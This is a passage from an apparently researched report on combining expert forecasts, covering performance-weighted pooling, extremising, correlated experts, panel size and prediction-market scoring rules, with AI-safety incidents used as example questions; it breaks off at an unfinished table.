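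Averaging the ends of the ranges instead of the distributions loses this advantage. If one expert's range is 0 to 1 and another's is 10 to 11, the average range is 5 to 6, which is just as narrow but overlaps neither. These combined forecasts scored below 0.05 in 18 of the 33 studies. Averaging experts' medians can also give a poor best guess. In a study for the US Centers for Disease Control, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 ground beef samples had tested positive for salmonella. The average of their medians was 533, while the median of the averaged distributions was close to the true figure of 200.

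### Should the better experts count for more?

Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, found that performance weights beat equal weights in 32 of the 33 studies, or 31 when the weights varied from question to question. But they tested the weights on the same seed questions used to set them, which favors the performance weights.

In 2008, Robert Clemen tested whether performance weights would keep their advantage on new questions. He removed one seed question at a time, calculated the weights from the rest and tested them on the missing question. Performance weights did better in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be luck. Shi-Woei Lin and Chih-Hsing Cheng then used the same method on more of the old studies. They found a significant advantage in a set of 28 studies but not in a set of 40.

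Cooke replied that removing one seed at a time is unfair to performance weights. Suppose one expert gives a coin an 80% chance of heads and another gives it 20%, and ten tosses produce five heads and five tails. Both experts have done equally well, so they get equal weight and the combined forecast is 50%. If the critic removes one tail, the first expert gets four times the second's weight based on the remaining nine tosses, and the combined forecast for heads rises to 68%. The critic then tests this forecast on the removed tail, which had a forecast probability of only 32%. A removed head also gets only 32%, because removing it shifts the weight to the second expert. Multiplied over all ten tosses, these probabilities come to about a hundredth of what equal weights would have given.

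Cooke is right that most of this loss comes from the test. On ten new tosses with five heads, the 68% forecast would give the result half the probability that a 50% forecast would. But that smaller loss does come from choosing weights from so little evidence.

Colson and Cooke therefore removed a fifth of the seeds at a time. In a study with ten seeds, they set the weights using eight, tested them on the other two, and repeated this for all 45 ways of choosing the eight. Performance weights had the better combined score in 26 of the 33 studies, which would happen about one time in a thousand if there were no real difference. In the larger collection, Cooke and colleagues found that performance weights did better in 42 of 49 studies.

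On the held-out seed questions, the weighted forecasts had an average statistical accuracy of 0.43, against 0.54 for equal weights. (A perfectly calibrated forecaster would average 0.5.) The weighted forecasts still scored higher overall, because the overall score multiplies statistical accuracy by informativeness and they were about twice as informative. A security team choosing between two precautions may need their narrower ranges, but a regulator who wants to know how bad things could plausibly get has reason to prefer the wider ranges from equal weights.

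There is some evidence that performance weights bring the central estimate closer to the truth. In Cooke and colleagues' data, the average of the experts' medians was typically 1.65 times as far from the truth as the median of the weighted distribution, and 1.46 times as far as the median of the equal-weight distribution. Most of the gain therefore came from combining whole distributions, since the equal-weight median was only about 13% farther from the truth than the weighted one. That 13% may be an overestimate, because the comparison used the same seed questions to set the weights and to test them. Justin Eggstaff and colleagues used separate seed questions for the two steps in data from older studies, and found that the weighted median was closer to the truth than the equal-weight median in 74% of 75 million test predictions.

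Cooke and colleagues tested the "random expert hypothesis", which holds that the experts on a panel don't really differ and that a good score on ten seeds is just luck. They estimate that luck could explain the differences between experts in about a fifth of the 49 panels they studied. For each panel, they shuffled the answers to each seed among the members 1,000 times, which created imaginary experts with a random mixture of everyone's answers. If the differences were only luck, the real panel's average accuracy should be above 95% of the shuffled averages in two or three of the 49 studies, but it was in 20.

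This is strong evidence that some experts are better than others at the seed questions. But a short test can fail to show which experts are better even when they differ a great deal. The evidence therefore doesn't refute the view that equal weights are at least as good, although Cooke and colleagues argue that it does. In a 2018 study of ice sheets with 20 experts and 16 seed questions, the researchers calculated the weights from every possible set of 13 seed questions. Eight experts received some weight at least once, and seven of those eight had weights ranging from zero to 100% depending on which three questions were left out.

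Performance weights also help less when no expert on the panel is very good. In the 49 studies, their combined score was about 2.1 times that of equal weights when the best expert's statistical accuracy was above 0.5, but only 1.2 times when it was not. The number of experts and seeds made less difference.

### What discussion changed

The Great Barrier Reef study used the IDEA protocol without performance weights and tested real forecasts, such as how much bleaching would occur on the reef. Hemming and colleagues randomly divided the participants into eight groups of nine or ten, and could check 13 of the 14 answers within months.

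The groups' 80% ranges typically contained nine of the 13 true values before discussion and ten afterwards. Ten is close to the 10.4 expected from perfect calibration, and even a perfectly calibrated group would get nine or fewer about a quarter of the time.

The effect on individuals' best guesses was clearer. Of the 44 people who changed at least one, 36 became more accurate overall, and about two-thirds of a typical person's changes were in the right direction. The groups' averages moved less, and only 52% of their changes were improvements. Still, six of the eight groups ended up more accurate than three-quarters of the individuals. Combining the guesses of all 58 people who finished was no more accurate than using those of an average group of five to nine.

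No control group revised its answers without discussion, so some of the improvement may have come from thinking again. Neither years of experience nor participants' ratings of their own expertise predicted accuracy. Men's ranges typically contained 61% of the true values and women's 81%, yet when asked to name experts, participants had recommended more than twice as many men as women. An organiser who recruits by reputation could easily end up with a panel that is more overconfident than the field as a whole.

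All these questions were about quantities, whereas most AI safety events either happen or don't, so geopolitical forecasts are a closer match. Discussion may make experts' errors more alike. *Classical meets modern in the IDEA protocol for structured expert judgement* tested this on geopolitical forecasts and found that the experts lost only a little independence, while the group's accuracy improved enough to make up for it. AI safety specialists' errors are probably correlated already, so discussion may reduce their independence less. It may also improve their accuracy more if some of them know things that the others don't.

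### Seed questions for AI safety

The best seed questions, according to Hanea and Nane, ask for predictions about the same subject as the main questions and have answers that arrive soon after the panel meets. Questions about a neighbouring subject or about the past are second best. General-knowledge questions don't work, because experts are no better at them than anyone else and their performance on them doesn't predict how well they judge their own field.

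Developers or outside testers could supply unpublished evaluation results for seed questions, such as how many of 1,000 test runs ended with the model trying to get round a restriction. Few other fields produce so many new results so quickly. However, panellists who work for the developer may already know the results, in which case the seed tests their memory. The organiser would have to use results from several companies and excuse each expert from questions about their own. This would complicate the scoring because the experts would not all have answered the same seeds.

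Next quarter's incident counts are closer to what the panel is for, and they avoid the memory problem. But the numbers may be too small for the Classical Model, which treats every quantity as continuous. Hanea and Nane give the example of an expert who is asked how many of ten coral reefs will become diseased and whose median is one. The only lower number she can give is zero, but making zero her 5% quantile would mean a 5% chance that fewer than zero reefs become diseased. An expert who expects one break-in next quarter would have the same difficulty. Counting something more common, such as all the reports added to a public incident database, would be better.

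Skill on seed questions about test scores may not carry over to the main questions. Someone who can predict test scores may know a lot about models but little about how companies configure their test environments or when they disclose a failure. The form of the question matters too. Hanea and Nane argue that seeds should have exactly the same format as the main questions, and they cite two studies in which people who were good at giving quantiles tended to be worse at judging how quantities depend on one another. The Classical Model has a version for yes/no events, but few people have used it and it needs many more seeds. Good ranges for test scores are therefore weak evidence that an expert's probability for an event such as a break-in is well calibrated.

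Incidents also depend on what people decide to do, and Colson and Cooke warn that predictive expertise may not exist where behaviour largely determines the outcome. The most similar panels in Cooke's table of 58 studies had mixed results. On a geopolitical panel of eight experts with 18 seeds, performance weights raised statistical accuracy from 0.20 to 0.43. On a political violence panel of 16 experts with 21 seeds, they lowered it from 0.44 to 0.13, even though accuracy was tested on the same seeds used to set the weights.

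An AI safety panel could therefore use seed questions first to show its members how overconfident they are, and only then consider weighting their answers by performance. Colson and Cooke suggest that the organiser might choose equal weights if performance weights do better on the full set of seeds but worse on seeds left out when calculating the weights. Hanea and Nane recommend at least 15 seeds for a panel with up to 35 main questions. The ransomware panel's experts already had about 50 estimates to make, so even 15 seeds would have added nearly a third to their work.

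## How should a few probabilities be combined, and how many forecasters are enough?

An organiser who has no seed questions can't weight the experts by performance and needs some other formula. Suppose five experts put the chance that hackers will steal a leading AI model's weights next year at 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 40%. Four common formulas turn these answers into very different forecasts:

| Formula | Forecast |
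|---|---|
| Mean | 11.6% |
| Median (the middle answer) | 5% |
| Geometric mean of the odds | 5.7% |
| Geometric mean of the odds, extremised by a factor of 1.5 | 1.5% |

The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, so a 10% chance means odds of 1 to 9, or 0.11. To get the geometric mean, the organiser multiplies the five odds together and takes the fifth root. It is easier to average their natural logarithms, the log-odds:

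(−4.60 − 3.89 − 2.94 − 2.20 − 0.41) / 5 = −2.81.

Log-odds of −2.81 correspond to odds of 0.06, or a probability of 5.7%. Extremising means moving a combined forecast further from 50%. Here the organiser multiplies −2.81 by 1.5 and gets −4.21, or a probability of 1.5%.

The mean is almost eight times the extremised forecast. A precaution that costs 5% of the loss it would prevent is worth taking for a developer who relies on the mean, but not for one who relies on the extremised forecast. The formula matters much less for events near 50%. If every expert's answer were 40 percentage points higher (41%, 42%, 45%, 50% and 80%), all four formulas would give between 45% and 54%. Near zero, a small difference in percentage points is a large difference in odds, so going from 1% to 2% changes the log-odds as much as going from 50% to 67%.

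### What each formula assumes

According to *Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026), the mean is correct if one expert has the right picture of the situation and nobody can tell which. For example, the expert who said 40% may think that a hostile government has already recruited an employee, while the others think it hasn't. If all five pictures are equally likely to be right, the overall probability is the average of the five answers.

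*Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026), a study of AI forecasting systems, also points out that the mean's Brier score is never worse than the average of the members' scores. The geometric mean has no such guarantee. If the theft happens, the five experts score 0.803 on average, the mean scores 0.781, and the geometric mean scores 0.889, which is worse than the average expert. If it doesn't happen, the geometric mean does best, with 0.003 against 0.013 for the mean, but this advantage is far smaller than its disadvantage if the theft happens.

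Very low answers have a strong effect on the geometric mean. If the first expert said 0.01% instead of 1%, the geometric mean would fall from 5.7% to 2.3%, while the arithmetic mean would barely move. If she said 0%, the geometric mean would be zero whatever the others said. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2026), which tests formulas on forecasts by language models, accepts a result of zero as a convention. An organiser could instead replace 0% with a small number, but the combined forecast would depend on which one. Using 0.1% gives 3.7%, and using 0.01% gives 2.3%.

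The median doesn't depend on how far away the extreme answers are. It would still be 5% if the highest answer were 90%. That helps if the expert who gave that answer made a typing error or misread the question, but hurts if she knows something the others don't.

Tammet and colleagues also simulated the effect of using the wrong formula to combine two forecasts. When the forecasters had independent evidence, the correct method was to multiply their odds. Measured by the logarithmic score, using the mean instead lost 21% of the achievable gain over always answering 50%, and using the geometric mean lost 17%. But when only one of the forecasts applied and nobody knew which, the mean was correct, the geometric mean was almost as good, and multiplying the odds did worse than always answering 50%. Either average is therefore safer for an organiser who doesn't know how the experts' evidence is related.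 However, the simulated events happened about half the time, and the two averages differ much more when events are unlikely.

### When to extremise

Forecasters who know they have seen only part of the evidence tend to stay close to the base rate. If they have seen different parts, someone who had seen all of it might be more confident than any of them. An average can't be more extreme than the most extreme forecast, so the organiser may have to move the average further from the base rate.

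*Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) illustrates this with coin flips. If two experts have seen the same flip, they have one piece of evidence between them, so averaging their forecasts is sensible. If they have seen different flips and both came up heads, the second flip is additional evidence, so the combined forecast should be more confident than either expert's.

The same reasoning applies to the stolen weights. Suppose thefts have a base rate of 1% a year, and two experts both say 5%, which multiplies the odds by about 5.2. If both relied on the same leaked security report, the combined estimate should stay at 5%. But if one read the report and the other heard a separate warning from a contractor, the two pieces of evidence together multiply the odds by about 27, and the probability rises to 21.5%.

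The usual way of extremising gets this case badly wrong. Multiplying the log-odds by 1.5 turns 5% into 1.2%. The formula starts from 50%, so it counts a forecast of 5% as strong evidence against a theft, even though both experts had found evidence for one.

Neyman and Roughgarden (2021), in *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?*, avoid this mistake by moving the average away from the base rate instead of away from 50%. With every term in log-odds, the idea becomes:

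Combined forecast = base rate + factor × (average forecast − base rate).

For the original five experts and a factor of 1.5, the combined forecast is 4.3% if the base rate is 10%, 6.1% if it is 5%, and 9.4% if it is 2%. The 1.5% forecast in the table at the start is correct only if the base rate is 50%, which is implausibly high for stolen model weights. However, the base rate of an AI safety event is often unclear, and a wrong guess can push the forecast in the wrong direction.

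When the base rate is known, extremising can help a small group. Neyman and Roughgarden measure a forecast's improvement on the base rate as a share of the improvement possible for someone with all the experts' evidence. In the worst case, with five experts, choosing one at random achieves 20% of the possible improvement, averaging them achieves 34%, and extremising the average by the right factor achieves 41%. These figures assume that each additional expert's evidence adds less than the one before.

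The right extremising factor depends on how much evidence the experts share. *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (2015) concludes that forecasts from close collaborators need little extremising, while forecasts from widely different sources need a lot. *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (2014) adds that teams of superforecasters often need very little or none, because their members know a great deal and share it. A panel that has followed the IDEA protocol has also just shared its evidence in a discussion round.

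Overconfidence is another reason to be cautious about extremising. Tammet and colleagues show that if two experts have separate evidence but each overstates it by doubling her log-odds, the plain geometric mean of their odds is exactly right. Most of the experts in Cooke's studies were overconfident, so an organiser who extremises an untested panel may be making forecasts that are already too extreme even more so.

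### Twenty-one formulas compared

Hanea and colleagues compared 21 formulas for combining forecasts from groups of about ten people. One set of forecasts was about whether 25 social and behavioural science findings had held up when other researchers repeated the studies. The other two sets were about geopolitical events, and the team could test only some of the formulas on those sets.

An extremised mean did best on at least three of four performance measures in every set. The plain mean was the worst on at least two, and the median was among the worst on at least one. But the differences were small. Brier scores ranged from 0.11 to 0.15 on the replication questions, and only from 0.09 to 0.10 on one of the geopolitical sets. Hanea and colleagues don't consider any of the results conclusive.

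The researchers also chose how strongly the winning formula should extremise after seeing which setting worked best on the same questions, an advantage no real panel would have. On the replication questions, the formula turned an average of 60% into 77%. Applied to the five experts' mean of 11.6%, it would give about 0.03%, or one chance in 3,900, although no expert gave a probability below 1%. A setting that works for replication studies, many of which succeed, can produce absurd forecasts for rare events.

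Hanea and colleagues explain that extremising worked because the groups' averages were on the right side of 50% more than 84% of the time. Forecasts of rare events are nearly always on the right side of 50% because the events seldom happen. Extremising will therefore appear to improve a panel's record each year until an event happens that the panel had given a probability near zero.

The median's poor result suggests that outlying answers often contained information. In a group that has discussed the question, someone who still disagrees with everyone else may have a good reason. In the one set where groups did not follow the IDEA protocol, the median did slightly better than the mean. So the mean seems a reasonable default after a discussion, and the median is worth considering when nobody has had a chance to catch mistakes.

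Four of the five formulas with the best Brier scores on the replication questions used the gap between each person's lowest and highest probability, for example by giving more weight to people with narrower ranges. An IDEA panel already collects these ranges, so the organiser could try this without gathering more data. But the evidence comes from only 25 questions, and a narrow range may also reflect overconfidence.

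### Why ten experts can be worth fewer than two

No formula can remove a mistake that everyone on the panel makes. The rule for converting correlated experts into independent ones follows from the squared error of their average. If each of n experts has an expected squared error of σ², and the errors of any two have correlation ρ, it contains n terms for the experts' own errors and n(n − 1) terms for pairs of experts:

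Expected squared error of the average = [nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ²] / n² = σ² × [1 + (n − 1)ρ] / n.

For m independent experts it would be σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

As n grows, m approaches 1/ρ.

| Experts on the panel | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.8 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 3.6 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 5.3 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| 30 | 7.7 | 1.9 | 1.2 |
| No limit | 10 | 2 | 1.25 |

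Ten experts whose errors have a pairwise correlation of 0.5 provide less information than two independent experts, and adding another twenty hardly helps. Two experts whose errors have a correlation of 0.1 provide exactly as much information as those ten.

Nobody has measured this correlation for AI safety panels, but there are reasons besides shared reading to expect it to be high. Experts at the same company see the same internal results and have the same reasons to trust its security, while outsiders all lack the same evidence. In the spring of 2026, a panel of thirty outsiders would have been as unaware of Anthropic's January break-in as a panel of three. The field is also small, so many specialists know one another and have heard the same arguments, and perhaps the same probabilities, at the same events.

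An organiser can estimate the correlation from past questions only if the panel has answered many of them. Recruiting people with different employers and backgrounds is more practical.

Another approach is the "surprisingly popular" method, in which each expert answers a question and predicts how many of the others will give each answer. The organiser then picks the answer that was more common than predicted. Suppose the organiser asks a panel of ten whether a company has had a break-in, and three of them have heard about an undisclosed one. They say "yes" but expect only 20% of the panel to agree, because they know the news isn't public. The other seven say "no" and expect just 5% to say "yes". The average prediction for "yes" is 9.5% and the actual share is 30%, so the organiser picks "yes" although most of the panel said "no".

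In published tests, the method made about a fifth fewer errors than a simple majority vote. It is hard to use on a small panel, where one person's answer can change the share by ten percentage points or more. It is also designed for questions that some people can already answer, and nobody has inside knowledge of whether hackers will succeed next year. Hanea and colleagues mention a version for numerical estimates, in which people also predict the group's average, and suggest it might suit groups that share information. The organiser would probably have to ask for the predictions before showing the first-round answers, because otherwise people would mostly repeat what they had just seen.

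### How many forecasters?

In Rethink Priorities' *How does forecast quantity impact forecast quality on Metaculus?*, Charles Dillon analysed 626 yes/no questions from Metaculus, a forecasting site, to see how accuracy changes with the number of forecasters. He looked at the site's combined forecast, a median weighted towards recent answers, a quarter of the way through each question's life. Each doubling of forecasters was associated with a 0.012 improvement in the Brier score. At that rate, going from 8 forecasters to 128 would improve the score about as much as going from perfectly calibrated forecasts of 73% to perfectly calibrated forecasts of 82%. The 95% confidence interval ran from an improvement of 0.026 to a deterioration of 0.002, so the data don't rule out there being no effect.

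Because questions with many forecasters may be easier, Dillon also followed 163 questions as more people answered them. The average Brier score was 0.236 with two forecasters, 0.197 with eight, 0.193 with sixteen and 0.179 with thirty-two. Most of the improvement came before the tenth forecaster, and he concluded that he would trust a forecast from ten people about as much as one from thirty. But some of the improvement may have come from news that appeared between the second person's forecast and the thirty-second's.

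Another way to deal with differences in difficulty is to take questions that at least 150 people have answered and draw random groups of various sizes from those people. On Metaculus, this also shows roughly logarithmic gains from larger groups, so going from 10 to 20 forecasters helps about as much as going from 100 to 200, or somewhat more. Small groups differ a lot in score, and the differences level off at around 30 members. Timing is still a problem, because a larger group is more likely to include someone who answered recently and had seen the latest news.

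These results probably overstate how useful large panels would be in AI safety. Metaculus forecasters are a varied crowd, so twenty more of them may bring new information that twenty more specialists from the same few companies might not. The evidence is also weakest for panels of the size an organiser is likely to have, because very few of Dillon's questions had fewer than a dozen forecasters.

Some research suggests that larger groups can even do worse when they decide by majority vote. Mirta Galesic of the Santa Fe Institute argues that moderately sized groups do better than large ones when most questions are easy and a few are hard. If each expert has only a 40% chance of being right about a hard question, a majority of five will be right about 32% of the time, and a majority of 31 only about 13%. The smaller group does better because its majority is more likely to differ from prevailing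 expert opinion by chance. This is no reason to keep a panel small if the organiser averages probabilities, because an average doesn't turn a slight majority into a confident "no".

### Picking the best few

If some forecasters are better than others, it may help to use only the best, but relying on a single forecaster is risky. *The Wisdom of Small Crowds* (Mannes, Soll and Larrick, 2012) gives the example of Sung Won Sohn, the most accurate of about 50 economists in a *Wall Street Journal* survey for the second half of 2005. In the next half-year, Sohn ranked 34th on economic growth and 32nd on inflation.

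Mannes and colleagues ranked people by past accuracy and averaged the estimates of the top few. They tested this on about 31,700 estimates from laboratory experiments and 28,000 forecasts by professional economists. In the laboratory data, averaging everyone's estimates reduced the error by 37% compared with a typical individual. Using only the person with the best record so far reduced it by 25%, and averaging a small group with the best records reduced it by 42%. For the economists, groups chosen on their most recent forecasts reduced the error by 26%, compared with 21% for the whole panel. Three to six people were usually enough.

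In *The Wisdom of Smaller, Smarter Crowds*, Goldstein, McAfee and Suri found a larger advantage in fantasy football, where people manage imaginary teams of real players. Each week a manager names one player as captain, whose points count double. A typical manager's captains earned 212 points over the 2012/13 season. Choosing the most popular captain each week would have earned about 280, whether the choices came from all 61,635 managers in the test or just 30 picked at random. Using only the choices of the managers with the best results in earlier seasons would have earned more than 300, for every top group of 10,000 or fewer.

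Selection doesn't always help, however. On Metaculus, groups of 5 to 30 people with the best reputation scores have generally done no better than the whole crowd, and on questions with at least 100 forecasters they have done worse. This may be partly because the best forecasters' answers had gone out of date. Some evidence also suggests that choosing people for what they add to the group works better than choosing them for their own scores. *Identifying Expertise to Extract the Wisdom of Crowds* analysed 1,233 people's forecasts of almost 200 current events. Giving weight only to those who improved the crowd's forecast worked better than weighting everyone equally or weighting people by their individual accuracy. That fits the correlation formula, since a forecaster with an ordinary record can be valuable if her mistakes differ from everyone else's.

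All these methods need many people with long records. Jack Soll explains in Fuqua School of Business' *Are Crowds Wiser Than Individuals?* that select crowds are meant for cases with 30, 40 or perhaps 100 people to choose from. The small elite crowds that Atanasov and colleagues tested came from an even larger pool. An organiser who has ten willing AI safety specialists without forecasting records has no basis for choosing among them and should probably keep all ten.

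### Specialists or forecasters?

The organiser could instead recruit people with a good forecasting record but no special knowledge of AI. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (technicalities, Misha_Yagudin and Arb, 2022) found little direct evidence for the common belief that such forecasters beat specialists. Only one study in the review compared a crowd of forecasters with a crowd of experts. It was unpublished, and the forecasters did about 3% better. In the study rated best in the review, forecasters and health professionals did about equally well.

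The review also corrects the famous claim that superforecasters beat US intelligence analysts with access to secret information by 30%. The claim comes from a tournament that the intelligence community sponsored between 2011 and 2015. The 30% figure compares the analysts' internal prediction market with the best method of the Good Judgment Project, the research team that won the tournament. That method combined forecasts from a large pool of people, most of whom were not superforecasters, gave more weight to those with good records, and extremised the result. The researchers chose it as the best of about twenty methods after the outcomes were known. A simple average of the project's forecasters did notably worse than the analysts, and a prediction market among the project's forecasters did about as well as the analysts' market. Much of the 30% advantage therefore seems to have come from the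 formula used to combine the forecasts.

None of these comparisons was about AI. Technicalities and colleagues give a 40% probability that expertise matters more in a complex field like machine learning. They suggest looking for machine-learning specialists who are keen on forecasting. Warren Hatch of Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the project, replied that the best results come from using both kinds of people.

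The correlation formula supports Hatch's view. If ten specialists' errors have a correlation of 0.5 with each other, adding an eleventh such specialist reduces the expected squared error of their average by less than 1%. Adding instead a generalist whose own squared error is 50% larger than a specialist's reduces it by 15%, if her errors are uncorrelated with theirs. In practice she would read many of the same reports as the specialists. If that gave her errors a correlation of 0.3 with each of theirs, the reduction would be only 4%, still about five times the reduction from an eleventh specialist.

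## How does a market with few traders arrive at a price?

The price in a prediction market depends on who trades, in what order, and how much each trader is willing to lose. These details matter less with hundreds of traders, but with ten they can move the price far from what the traders believe. By contrast, an organiser who averages a panel's answers can work out exactly how much each answer affected the result.

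Many markets use an order book, a public list of offers to buy and sell. Suppose a contract pays $1 if a leading developer discloses next year that one of its AI agents broke into another company's systems. Fay offers to buy contracts at 20 cents, Gus offers to sell some at 45 cents, and nobody else has posted an offer. No trade happens until someone accepts one of these offers. If one newcomer buys from Gus and the next sells to Fay, the price of the last trade is first 45 cents and then 20 cents. Anyone who reads that price as a probability sees it fall from 45% to 20%, although there has been no news and nobody has changed their mind.

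The midpoint between the highest bid and the lowest offer is steadier, but it means little when the gap is wide. *Probabilistic Beliefs in Forecasting and Prediction Markets* (Hassoun, 2026) describes an election market with a best bid of 47 cents and a best offer of 53, where the midpoint of 50 is three cents from each. In the market with Fay and Gus, the midpoint of 32.5 is 12.5 cents from each. According to Hassoun, Polymarket normally displays the midpoint but switches to the last price when the gap exceeds 10 cents, so its users would see the 45% or the 20%.

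Nobody fills the gap partly because of a chicken-and-egg problem, which Chen and Pennock describe in *A Utility Framework for Bounded-Loss Market Makers*. Traders stay away because there are so few others to trade with. Posting an offer also gives away information with little chance of a benefit, and it can lose the trader money. If Gus leaves his offer up overnight and a developer discloses a break-in the next morning, whoever reads the news first can buy contracts from him at 45 cents that are about to pay $1. The risk is greater if a developer's employees can trade, because they may know about a break-in weeks before the public does.

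*Combinatorial Information Market Design* (Hanson, 2003) considers an extreme case where one person knows something about an event and everyone else knows that they don't. Nobody has a reason to bet against her, so an ordinary market can't acquire her information. Questions about how a particular company tests its models may come close to this case.

### Paying a program to trade

A sponsor can solve this problem with an automated market maker, a program that always offers to buy and sell at prices set by a formula. The sponsor covers any money the program loses. Chen and Pennock point out that this subsidy also gives people a reason to take part, because traders as a group can expect to gain, whereas in an ordinary market one trader's profit is another's loss.

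The best-known formula is Robin Hanson's logarithmic market scoring rule, or LMSR. The program sells YES contracts, which pay $1 if the event happens, and NO contracts, which pay $1 if it doesn't. If traders hold y YES contracts and n NO contracts, the program calculates

C = b × ln(e^(y/b) + e^(n/b)),

and charges each buyer the amount by which her purchase raises C. The sponsor chooses b, the liquidity parameter. A larger b means that traders have to buy more contracts to move the price.

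The price p of a YES contract is the rate at which C rises as y rises:

p = e^(y/b) / (e^(y/b) + e^(n/b)).

The price of a NO contract is 1 − p, which equals e^(n/b) divided by the same sum. Rearranging this gives C = n − b × ln(1 − p). Buying YES contracts doesn't change n, so raising the price from p0 to p1 costs

b × ln((1 − p0) / (1 − p1)).

With b = 100, a trader who moves the price from 10% to 50% pays 100 × ln(0.9/0.5), or about $59. She gets 220 contracts at an average price of 27 cents, with the first costing 10 cents and the last 50. If the event happens, she receives $220, a profit of $161. If it doesn't, she loses her $59.

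Her profit if the event happens also equals b × ln(p1/p0), which is b times the amount by which her forecast beats the previous one on the logarithmic score. If the event doesn't happen, her loss is b times the amount by which her forecast scores worse. *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation* (Hanson, 2007) describes the system as a scoring rule that people take turns using, with each paying off the person before. Because the logarithmic score is proper, a trader who doesn't mind risk expects the highest profit if she moves the price to exactly what she believes. This holds even if nobody else is trading, so the lone expert in Hanson's example has both a counterparty and a reason to reveal what she knows.

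Suppose a second trader then lowers the price from 50% to 30%, and the event happens. The first trader gains $161, the second loses $51, and the sponsor pays the difference, which is 100 × ln(0.3/0.1) = $110. The sponsor would have paid the same amount if one person had moved the price from 10% to 30%. The sponsor's cost therefore depends only on the opening price, the final price and the outcome, however many people trade in between.

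The sponsor loses most when traders become certain of an event that the opening price made unlikely. If the price rises from p0 to 100% and the event happens, the loss is b × ln(1/p0). With b = 100:

| Opening price | Largest possible loss | Average loss if the opening price is right and traders always end up certain |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | $69 | $69 |
| 10% | $230 | $33 |
| 1% | $461 | $6 |

The 50% row gives the usual formula for the largest loss, b × ln 2. A sponsor who opens at 1% has to set aside nearly seven times as much, but can expect to get most of it back, because 99 times in 100 the event doesn't happen and the loss is about $1. Opening a 1% event at 50% would reduce the largest loss, but the first trader could expect to make about $64 by moving the price to 1%, which the sponsor could have done for free.

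Traders also have little incentive to correct errors in small probabilities. With b = 100, raising the price from 1% to 2% costs about $1. Someone who thinks 1% was right has to risk $69 to move it back, for a profit of $1 if the event doesn't happen. Her expected gain is 31 cents, which hardly justifies the time it takes to read the question. An AI safety market can therefore stay at twice the probability that most informed people would give.

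### Manifold's formula

Manifold's yes/no markets use a different kind of formula. *Maniswap* starts from a simple version, in which the program holds a pool of y YES shares and n NO shares and keeps the product of y and n constant. In the LMSR, y and n instead count the shares that traders hold. The price of a YES share in the simple version is n/(y + n).

Suppose the pool holds 3 YES and 2 NO shares, so their product is 6 and the price of YES is 40%. A trader bets 1 unit of play money on YES. The program turns it into one YES and one NO share, which together always pay 1, and adds them to the pool. The pool now holds 4 YES and 3 NO shares, and the product is 12. To bring the product back to 6, the program gives the trader 2 YES shares, which leaves 2 YES and 3 NO. She has paid 0.5 per share, and the price has risen to 3/5, or 60%. For a bet of any size x, *How manipulable are prediction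 markets?* (Rasooly and Rozzi, 2025) gives the number of YES shares the trader receives as x(x + y + n)/(x + n), where y and n are the numbers of YES and NO shares in the pool before the bet.

The price jumped by 20 percentage points because the pool was tiny. If it had held 300 YES and 200 NO shares, the same bet would have moved the price from 40% to 40.2%. Heavy trading doesn't by itself make the pool bigger, so a market with a large total volume can still be thin. Manifold's *Does a market's liquidity increase as more people trade?* explains that the money people have already bet is tied up in their shares, so a new bet has to be matched by the pool or by someone's standing offer.

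The person who creates a market pays for its pool and, as with the LMSR, is buying information. In Manifold's example, a subsidy of 100 buys 100 YES and 100 NO shares. If traders move the price to 90%, the pool ends up with 33 YES and 300 NO. If the event then happens, only the YES shares pay, so the creator gets 33 back and loses 67. If it doesn't happen, the creator gets 300 back. Manifold's *Why does creating a market cost M$?* therefore warns that a more accurate market returns less of the subsidy.

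With equal numbers of shares, the simple formula always opens at 50%. Manifold's *Market details* describes a version that keeps y^w × n^(1 − w) constant, where w is the opening probability, so a pool of 100 YES and 100 NO shares can open at 10%. A user's proposal, *Manifold should do anything other than throwing away excess shares* (2025), indicates that the site was still using this type of formula in October 2025.

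For rare events, the price is harder to move in a constant-product market than in an LMSR, if both open at 50% and can lose at most $100. Raising the price from 1% to 2% costs $4.20 with the constant product and $1.50 with the LMSR. Near 50% the order reverses, and raising the price to 51% costs $2.00 with the constant product and $2.90 with the LMSR. Chen and Pennock show that, within a broad class of formulas with the same maximum loss, none can be more liquid than another at every price. *Uniform-Loss Automated Market Making for Prediction Markets* (Moallemi, Robinson and Zhu, 2026) shows how a sponsor can control how the expected loss varies with the price and over the life of the market, but it treats some loss as inevitable.

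### How much liquidity should the sponsor buy?

It may seem that a sponsor who can afford more liquidity should always provide it. Dudík, Rogers and colleagues (2017), in *A Decomposition of Forecast Error in Prediction Markets*, show that this can make the forecast worse. They split the error into three parts:

True probability − current price = sampling error + market-maker bias + convergence error.

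Sampling error is the true probability minus the price the traders would agree on if they traded only with one another. It arises because the traders are few and their beliefs are imperfect. Market-maker bias is that agreed price minus the price at which they would stop trading with the program. Convergence error is the stopping price minus the current price, which can differ because trading may not have finished.

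Take ten traders and an event with a true probability of 15%. Five of them believe 25%, and the other five believe 3.6%. In Dudík and colleagues' model, traders dislike risk, so each stops buying before the price reaches her own belief:

Contracts she holds = t × (log-odds of her belief − log-odds of the price).

A negative number means that she holds NO contracts. The number t is her risk tolerance, which is 10 for everyone here. If the LMSR opens at 50%, the log-odds of the price always equal the traders' combined holdings divided by b. Putting the two together gives the point where nobody wants to trade any more:

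Log-odds of the price = sum of (t × log-odds of belief) / (b + sum of t).

The ten traders' average log-odds are −2.2, or 10%, which is the price they would reach if they traded only with one another. When they trade with the program, the formula multiplies −2.2 by 100/(b + 100), so the price stops at 12% if b is 10 and at 25% if b is 100. The program acts like an extra trader with a risk tolerance of b whose estimate stays at the opening 50%, so when b is 100, the opening price has as much weight as all ten traders combined.

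A small b has its own disadvantage, because each trade then moves the price a long way. Suppose a trader from the sceptical group goes first, the two groups alternate, and everyone trades once and then adjusts her holdings in a second round:

| | b = 10 | b = 100 |
|---|---|---|
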